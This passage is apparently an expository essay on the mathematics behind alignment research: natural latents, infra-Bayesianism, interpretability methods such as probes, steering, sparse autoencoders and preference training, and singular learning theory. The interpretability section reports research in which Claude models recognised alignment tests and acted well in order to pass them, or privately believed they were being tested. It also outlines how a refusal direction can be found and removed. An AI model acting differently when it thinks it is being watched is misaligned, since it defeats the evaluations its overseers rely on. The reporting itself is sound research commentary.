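The conditions are easier to check with two batches of coin flips. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, Λ, is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and Alice flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The batches are not independent, because many heads in one make many heads in the other likely. Given Λ, all the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds almost exactly, because Alice can guess Λ from either batch alone, choosing 60% if more than half the flips are heads and 40% otherwise. The chance that she is wrong is less than one in a hundred million.

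Suppose Bob makes the same predictions about the flips but explains them differently, perhaps by the shape of the metal. If his latent makes the two batches independent, it must also determine the kind of coin. Otherwise both kinds would still be possible, and the first batch would help him predict the second by revealing the kind.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates this theorem into information theory from Wentworth and Lorell's original graphical models, which are standard in causal inference. The proof of the exact version is then very short. Let R be any latent that each of the parts X₁ and X₂ reveals, and let M be any latent that makes the parts independent. Write H(R | M) for the uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains once M is known. Because X₁ and X₂ each reveal R, any remaining uncertainty would be information that they still share given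 M. They share none given M, so H(R | M) = 0 and M determines R.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, since once he knows it, seeing it again can't help him predict the second. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of his only if the first batch determines it. The same argument applies to the second batch, so each batch alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

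Their own coin example is less tidy, because the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The second batch of flips nearly determines whether most flips in the first batch are heads. It leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

However, the majority result is not a natural latent. It fails mediation, because if the first batch has 700 heads, the second will probably have about 700 too, and "mostly heads" omits this. When a reader of *$500 Bounty Problem* proposed a similar one-bit summary of a coin's bias, the reply was "Not quite". Given the exact bias, the batches are independent, but 1,000 flips show the bias only to within a few percentage points. Rounding the bias makes it easier to estimate from either batch but leaves the batches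 more dependent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

### A flawed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy. In this form, one part need not determine the latent, but an observer who has seen one part must learn nothing more about the latent from the other. In their post introducing *Natural Latents*, they called their earlier paper based on this form "mediocre" because its guarantees were less satisfying than those of the "deterministic" form described above. They hoped to show that whenever a latent approximately meets the weaker conditions, some latent also meets the stronger ones, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the original.

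In April 2025 they offered $500 for an answer, and in August they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who had planned to try for the prize, studied the proof instead. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step was supposed to increase the error by at most a small multiple, but in some cases the increase had no limit.

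Lorell accepted that he and Wentworth had been wrong. In October he published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which repairs the step by using a different measure of error. Harwood and Gillen had only numerical evidence for the original measure. In the cases they could search, the error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

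Lorell proved the original conjecture in 2026, using the proof-checking language Lean and help from language models. His proof showed that a multiple of 1,771 is always enough, and other contributors have since reduced this to 96. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a multiple of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1.8 bits, which is more than the information in a coin toss. A multiple of 96 lowers that limit to less than 0.1 bits. The true value is probably near 2. A contributor has found that it is at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst case.

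A more basic difficulty is that the translation theorem assumes the two agents make exactly the same predictions about the observations. Wentworth pointed this out himself in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose Alice is almost certain that a cable delivers million-bit messages intact, Bob is almost certain that it delivers noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Whatever comes out of the cable surprises one of them by only about 50 bits more than the other, which is tiny for a message that long. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob needs no latent at all. Watching the cable work once would probably settle their disagreement, so the problem is most serious in situations that neither agent has seen, which is also where people most want to know what an AI system's concepts mean.

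Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is a rival to natural latents. According to *Condensation*, an introduction from November 2025, the theory has similar goals but starts from Shannon's work on efficient codes. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes it as a theory of how to organise descriptions of the world into conceptual parts. The theory also gives conditions under which two agents will use the same latents. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) set out to make the first mathematical comparison of the two theories.

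The mathematics in this work fits the Study Guide fairly well. A student who has taken a good probability course and knows some information theory can follow the main theorem, and none of the mathematics requires set theory or model theory. Proving the conjecture was much harder, though, and clearly took more than a broad but shallow education.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy works at ALTER, a research organisation, and began a PhD in learning theory at the Technion in Israel. She describes her doctoral and alignment research as "one and the same". She wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. Learning theory suits this aim because researchers can use it to prove guarantees about agents that start out ignorant of their surroundings.

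In early 2025 ALTER offered a course as a first step towards this research. The organisers, Gergely and Kōshin, planned six weeks from 17 March, each with an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of problems. Gergely, who has a PhD in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years, gave the lectures. Applicants needed the skill of a university mathematics student, but not a degree or much advanced knowledge, and had to submit solutions to two entry questions. A grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency, allowed the organisers to refund the $200 fee to anyone who completed the course.

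The course taught standard theory, including "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules for recognising spam, one of which is perfect, and discards every rule that makes a mistake on a training example. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of emails has less than a 0.95²²⁵ chance (about 1 in 100,000) of surviving 225 random examples. Even if the other 999 rules are all that bad, the chance that any of them survives is below 1%. So 225 examples are enough to be 99% sure of finding a rule at least 95% accurate. The course also introduced the theory of agents whose actions affect what happens next, and VC dimension, which extends results like the one above to infinite sets of rules.

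This version of the guarantee requires one of the rules to be perfect. Learning theorists use the term "realisability" for the general assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption is implausible for an agent in the real world, because that world contains other agents and the agent itself. In an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host introduced her work as a response to environments whose exact form the agent may be unable to consider.

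Ordinary Bayesian learning can go badly wrong in such cases. Suppose a reasoner believes that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the true rate is 51%. After 10,000 flips with 5,100 heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.5²⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁵ to 1, in favour of the 60% coin. The reasoner is now almost certain of something false, and more flips will usually make it more certain.

### Choosing by the worst case

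Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent might believe only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, without saying how likely each value is. It then chooses the policy π with the highest guaranteed average reward:

maximise over π the minimum, over all μ in the set, of E[reward | π, μ].

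Here μ is one of the distributions the agent considers possible, and E is the average reward that π earns if μ is correct.

Take an urn in which the share of red balls is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the rest are black. The agent can take a ticket that pays 10 points if the next ball is red, a ticket that pays 10 if it is black, or a certain 4 points. It can also toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. The average payments are:

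| Policy | If 30% are red | If 70% are red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Black ticket | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Certain payment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between tickets | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each average changes in a straight line between the two columns, so the worst case is always in one of them. If the infra-Bayesian agent had to choose without a coin, it would take the 4 points. A Bayesian who considered all shares equally likely would value either ticket at 5 and take one. With the coin, the infra-Bayesian agent can guarantee an average of 5, because a higher share of red lowers one ticket's average by as much as it raises the other's.

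Updating on evidence is harder. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent bets on red or black, and wins a point if the ball drawn is either that color or yellow. Betting on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, since all 60 black and yellow balls then win. Betting on red guarantees only 1/3, because there might be no yellow balls.

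Now the agent learns, before placing its bet, that the ball isn't yellow. If it updated every distribution by Bayes' rule, black would have a worst case of 0, because there might be no black balls, and red would still have a worst case of 1/3. The agent would then bet on red, abandoning the plan it had judged best. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by adding to each distribution the reward the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. A mix with few black balls has many yellow ones, so the added reward offsets the lower chance of drawing black, and the agent still bets on black. To stay consistent in this way, the agent has to take account of outcomes it knows did not happen.

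### From theorems to working agents

Much of the recent work concerns multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent's regret is how much less it earns than the best policy would have. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm for bandits described by sets of distributions and proves upper and lower bounds on regret.

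Appel and Kosoy then extended the most general known theory of regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian setting in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Kosoy acknowledged in *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* that their bounds are not quite as tight as those of the original theory. She also pointed out that their algorithm forms its beliefs in much the same way as a logical inductor. This line of work has kept some connection with the older one through its methods and through MIRI, which was among the funders.

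Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent in May 2026, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first tested it on two slot machines whose chances of paying lay in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8] and could change at every step. It always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents they compared it with did worse in their worst cases, but each had started out certain of one extreme combination of chances. The researchers note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

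Their trap experiment is more informative. One machine pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally costs 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agent does, and its estimate may be wrong. The median regrets were:

| Actual chance of a risky world | Bayesian agent's estimate | Infra-Bayesian regret | Bayesian regret |
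|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

So the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate estimate and much better than one with a terrible estimate, but its caution hurt its performance when the world was nearly always safe.

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box according to what it expects the agent to do. In their version, an open box holds 1 point, and the closed box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent did so in those cases. But the researchers had told it the payoffs and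 the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The program handles only very small problems, with a finite number of outcomes and a few hypotheses, and does not yet plan over several steps. Its regret also grows in proportion to time.

### Objections to infra-Bayesianism

Some critics find the rule too pessimistic, since people don't normally assume that everything outside their control will go as badly as possible. Its defenders can answer that the agent considers only the worst case within its set, so a narrower set makes it less cautious. But someone still has to choose the set, and the guarantee can fail if the set excludes the truth. If only 20% of the balls in the urn are red, for example, the red ticket is worth 2 points, not the guaranteed 3. A set that describes part of the world loosely is more likely to contain the truth than one exact distribution is to match it, so infra-Bayesianism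 reduces the problem of realisability but doesn't remove it.

Learning guarantees also tend to assume that the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from. Without this assumption, an agent may have to risk disaster to find out what is safe. The absence of traps is sufficient for learning in some infra-Bayesian settings, but the AI catastrophes that worry some researchers are traps.

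David Matolcsi, who has studied infra-Bayesianism closely, raised a different objection. He argued that most of its theorems answer questions that arise only within the framework. He made an exception for learning to solve Newcomb's problem, which people already cared about. The later regret bounds partly meet his objection, because learning theorists outside alignment study similar questions, but the bounds have not yet led to a method for training safer language models.

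The work is also hard to read, even for other theorists. Wentworth offered a prize for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others raised the total to $1,480. No entry did exactly what he had asked, and he awarded three-quarters of the money to Matolcsi for *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*. Diffractor and Vanessa wrote the original account, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, in 2020. They now warn there that its notation is obsolete and refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb covers ordinary reinforcement learning in the second part and generalises it in the third.

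## The view that linear algebra, probability and programming are enough for most work

Wentworth wants students to read widely, since nobody knows which tools the unsolved problems will need. Many researchers who work on trained networks give nearly the opposite advice. They tell students to learn a little mathematics very well, learn to program, and start running experiments. They claim this is enough for most of the work that people can usefully do now, so harder mathematics might still matter elsewhere. The claim is fairly easy to check because the main calculations in that work are short.

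### What the guides ask for

*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* is a short study list by Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and Jess Smith. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Nanda and Smith wrote the list because they thought newcomers "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required".

People who hold this view put linear algebra first. They think researchers should know what a basis is (a set of directions for giving a vector's coordinates), how to change from one basis to another, and why a vector space need not have one correct basis. This matters because the individual entries of an activation vector may not be the most meaningful way to divide it up.

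The probability on the list goes no further than topics like expected values, normal distributions, log likelihood and the central limit theorem. The calculus is gradients and the chain rule, which is enough to understand how training software finds the slope of the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w, and its error is (wx − y)², where y is the right answer. If w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the output is 6, and the chain rule gives a slope with respect to w of 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6. Software applies the same rule backwards through every layer to find the slopes for billions of weights.

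Nanda and Smith ask for at least as much programming as mathematics. One hard exercise is to write and train a tiny version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They think anyone who can do this basically understands the architecture.

Nanda gave much the same advice at greater length in September 2025. He called linear algebra by far the most valuable mathematics to learn, added some information theory and optimisation to the basics, and said other areas were generally not worth learning except for fun. One of his exercises shows the level of mathematics involved. The student collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtracts the model's average activations on the sad prompts from those on the happy ones, adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates text, and checks whether the text becomes happier.

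A career guide for research engineers in AI safety divides the path into seven levels of perhaps 100 to 200 hours each, with mathematics and introductory machine learning sharing one level. According to the guide, people used to need the mathematics to train networks, but software now does the differentiation, so many readers can probably get by with the first few sections of each course. The author was not yet a research engineer and relied mostly on other guides and conversations, so the guide is better evidence of common opinion than of what the job requires.

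A good practical argument for stopping at these three subjects is that experiments fail because of bugs, confounded data and badly chosen baselines, and a course in topology would not prevent these problems. Researchers who find a gap in their mathematics halfway through a project can fill it then, when they know what they need it for.

### A concept as the difference of two averages

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three requests that a model should refuse produce the activations (3, 5), (4, 7) and (5, 6), and three harmless requests produce (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2). Their difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction and length 1.

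A researcher can now do three things:

- *Read the concept.* Multiply each entry of an activation by the matching entry of u and add the results. The harmful requests score 5.8, 8.0 and 7.8, and the harmless ones 2.4, 1.4 and 2.8. A threshold of 4.7, halfway between the averages, separates them. Researchers call such a test a linear probe.
- *Add the concept.* Adding v to the harmless activation (1, 1) gives (4, 5), which scores 6.4. This is called steering.
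- *Remove the concept.* A new request with activation (5, 5) scores 7. Subtracting 7u leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtracting averages in this way. The calculation is easier than establishing what v measures. If the harmful prompts were also longer than the harmless ones, for example, v would partly measure length. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also warns that probes detect only correlations.

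This simple method has already helped to test a leading model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, reports that Anthropic's existing alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test", the rate rose to roughly 8%. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with no averaging needed, and more elaborate methods did no better. Steering can have side effects, so it is hard to be sure that the whole rise came from the model no longer suspecting a test.

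### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can subtract averages only if she already knows which concept she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions without labelled examples. It represents each activation as a sum of a few of those directions.

Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation as ĥ:

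z = ReLU(Ah + a), and ĥ = Dz + d.

A and D are matrices, a and d are vectors, and ReLU again sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of D are the learned directions. Training adjusts all four to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

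Suppose the learned directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with d = 0 and λ = 2, and take the activation h = (3, 4). The autoencoder could rebuild it in several ways:

| Strengths z | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

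Using one feature gives a lower loss than using two, even though both descriptions are exact. The third row has a still lower loss, because underestimating the feature slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. An encoder can produce these strengths by using the same three directions as the rows of A, with a = (−4, −4, −1). Before ReLU, the results are −1, 0 and 4.

The directions all have length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could make a direction ten times longer and its strength ten times smaller, which would reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation.

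The penalty also determines which features the autoencoder finds. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that without it, one could mix the features, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get exactly the same reconstruction. So the claim that a sparse autoencoder finds the network's own concepts depends on the assumption that the network uses few of them at a time.

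### Training on preferences

Developers often train chat models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to give each answer y a reward r(y) that fits their choices, and the developers then train the chat model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The aim is to maximise

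J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model has not changed and positive otherwise. A higher β penalizes change more heavily.

It takes only algebra and one inequality to find the best policy:

1. Define π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
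2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
3. Put this into J. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y)).
4. The sum that remains is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1, and it is zero only when π = π\*. Since Z does not depend on π, J is highest when π = π\*.

So the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r(y)/β), and rescales them to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1, the odds become e to 1, or about 73% to 27%. The alternatives do worse:

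| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Move to 73% and 27% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always give the better answer | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

With β = 10 the split is only about 52% to 48%. With β = 0.1 the better answer has a probability above 99.99%.

The same formula shows how a mistake in the reward can dominate the policy's output. Suppose the starting model gives some strange answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 20 points above everything else. With β = 1, the formula multiplies that answer's probability by e²⁰, about 485 million, before rescaling, so the answer then appears 99.8% of the time. With β = 2, it appears only about 2% of the time. Actual training might never sample such a rare answer, so it may not get close to this optimum. The example still shows why developers worry about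 errors in the reward for unusual answers, and it uses only the mathematics in the guides.

### What the formulas assume

A short formula is easy to apply where its assumptions are false. The reward formula, for example, assumes that one number per answer can represent what people prefer. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores fits, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

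Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders depend on a different assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction in its activations. The weak form is that it represents some concepts this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues found 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, up from 11 in 2023. Among the papers they classified, 11 report supporting examples, six report counterexamples, and nearly 40 assume the hypothesis to justify a method. They argue that this assumption can make a method seem theoretically justified when the supporting evidence concerns a different concept or layer.

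The days of the week are one counterexample. Language models represent them as points around a circle, and a rotation of about 51 degrees moves an activation from each day to the next. Adding a fixed vector v could not do this, because seven additions would have to lead back to the start, which requires 7v = 0 and therefore v = 0. Rotations are matrices, so the guides' linear algebra is still enough to describe the circle, but a researcher who only looks for single directions will miss it. Other studies have found spirals for numbers in addition problems.

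A concept can also look non-linear because the researcher is looking for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes for a disc's colour were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. To see how this can happen, suppose one entry of an activation is +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and another is +1 if I am playing black and −1 if I am playing white. Discs are then black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives zero, and no weighted sum can separate black from white, although a probe for "mine" needs only the first entry.

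Even a concept stored as a direction may be hard to read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing features linearly and reading them linearly. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with 2 units of cat and 3 of happy then has the activation (3.8, 2.4). Reading along the cat direction gives 3.8 instead of 2, because the happy direction points partly along cat. Reading with the vector (1, −0.75) gives the correct answer, but to increase the amount of cat one would still add (1, 0). Yao and colleagues make a similar point about the refusal study, which used one vector in two ways. Its length mattered when the researchers added it to activations, but only its direction mattered when they removed it.

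Leakage gets worse as more features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active, reading them all linearly takes roughly k² log m neurons, while reading them non-linearly takes only about k log(m/k). Doubling k roughly quadruples the first number and doubles the second. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which supports the idea that networks could store far more concepts than they have neurons.

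Theorems about why training should produce linear structure don't settle the matter either. Lee and colleagues note that these theorems apply to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

### How well the assumption is holding up

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong form is "almost certainly false" for today's main type of language model, but that directions approximate some concepts well enough to justify further use of linear methods. The weak form is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the concepts they meant. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to make a separate claim for each combination of model, layer, concept and dataset.

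*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour. If activations are sums of a few features from a fixed stock, sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. Peng and colleagues compare this to using a small vocabulary to describe the view from a window. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for both, but that word is no help when the tree appears alone. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are therefore worth keeping in a vocabulary of any size.

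They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger one, which counts against the common view that features keep splitting into narrower ones as an autoencoder grows. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older method. But they tested embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, so chat models may behave differently.

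The proofs behind this work use mathematics that the guides don't cover. To show that the set of features is unique under certain conditions, Peng and colleagues use Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions for pairing off the members of two sets. Garg and colleagues use Turán's theorem, which limits how many connections a network of points can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size. Both theorems are standard in undergraduate combinatorics. A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder without knowing either, but would need them to check the argument about when to trust its features.

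In autumn 2026, several researchers questioned whether the field had needed sparse autoencoders. Interpretability researchers had largely given up on studying single neurons because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the original evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job and 2–4% remained unexplained. He warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak responses and on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons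 as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also reports that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's activations as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds "John" for two inputs that have little else in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

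If these findings hold up, some interpretability work will need even less mathematics than Nanda and Smith recommend, because researchers could study the network's own neurons instead of learning a new set of directions. They would still rely on the linearity assumption, though, because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations.

### The pragmatic turn

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now picks concrete safety problems and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work this way.

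Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. Google DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 on them and judged their progress by how small an error they could achieve for a given number of active features. In hindsight, they could not say how useful a smaller error was unless it reached zero. They learned more from practical tests, such as testing their prediction that a probe built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

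Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had shifted from seeking a full account of network mechanisms towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what a model writes.

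Some of the new tools are still linear. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model is representing midway through its computation, averages matrices of derivatives over many examples. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations and discards the groups with poor results, but it still produces one matrix per layer.

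Natural language autoencoders drop the directions and replace the feature strengths z with text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The aim is again to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. These autoencoders helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Building them takes a lot of engineering but little new mathematics. However, a critical post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the explanations can contain fabricated claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods,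 which supports the explanations in those cases but does not guarantee that others will be correct.

The post's broader complaint is that when researchers judge interpretability by practical scores, only work that beats the baseline survives, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that people can substantially reduce the risks from AI without understanding intelligence from first principles. Nanda and Smith's list suits the second commenter's kind of research well. Someone who agrees with the first may need to know much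 more mathematics, although we can't tell from Newton's example which kinds they would need.

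## The view that advanced mathematics should explain and check trained networks

Subtracting averages can reveal a refusal direction, but it can't explain why training produced one or show whether another run on the same data would have produced a model that behaves differently. Since about 2023, several groups have argued that such questions need graduate mathematics, applied to real networks or to the methods people use to supervise them. They agree with empirical researchers that trained networks are the right thing to study, and with MIRI that testing is not enough, because tests are least likely to reveal the failures these groups fear most.

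These groups use quite different mathematics. The research organisation Timaeus applies algebraic geometry to training, and another, Simplex, studies what a network must represent to predict well. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations of networks that are precise enough to calculate with. AISI's work includes the complexity theory of debate, and ARIA funds formal proofs and category theory. They share the worry that, without a theory of training, developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are, in AISI's words, "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error".

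### Many weights, one function

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and any small change to the parameters changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. (More exactly, the second condition is that a matrix called the Fisher information is positive definite.) Neural networks fail both conditions. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

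Models that are not regular are called singular, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls neural networks prime examples. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to extend Bayesian statistics to such models. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, replaces the number of parameters as a measure of complexity.

To define λ, take a point where the error is at a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose error is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

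V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. So λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the error.

Two small models show the difference. Each has two weights, w₁ and w₂, between −1 and 1. The regular model has error w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the centre of the square. The singular model has error w₁²w₂², the first section's example from algebraic geometry, which is zero along both axes. In the regular model, the weights with error below ε form a disc that covers πε/4 of the square. In the singular model, they form a cross that covers √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of it:

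| Allowed error ε | Share of the square, regular model | Share of the square, singular model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

The area of the disc shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1. The area of the cross shrinks roughly like √ε, but a logarithmic factor slows the shrinking, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

For every regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so classical statistics could just count them. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out that the λ of a singular model also depends on the data it learns from. Calculating λ exactly for a large network is usually infeasible. Even the proof that λ is always a fraction relies on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a deep theorem in algebraic geometry that lets mathematicians replace a complicated crossing with simpler ones.

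### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner gives each region of weight space a probability that depends on how well its weights explain the data. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of that probability, up to a constant that is the same for every region, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Watanabe proved that after n training examples

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

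where L is the average error per example at the best point in the region. The terms left out stay bounded as n grows.

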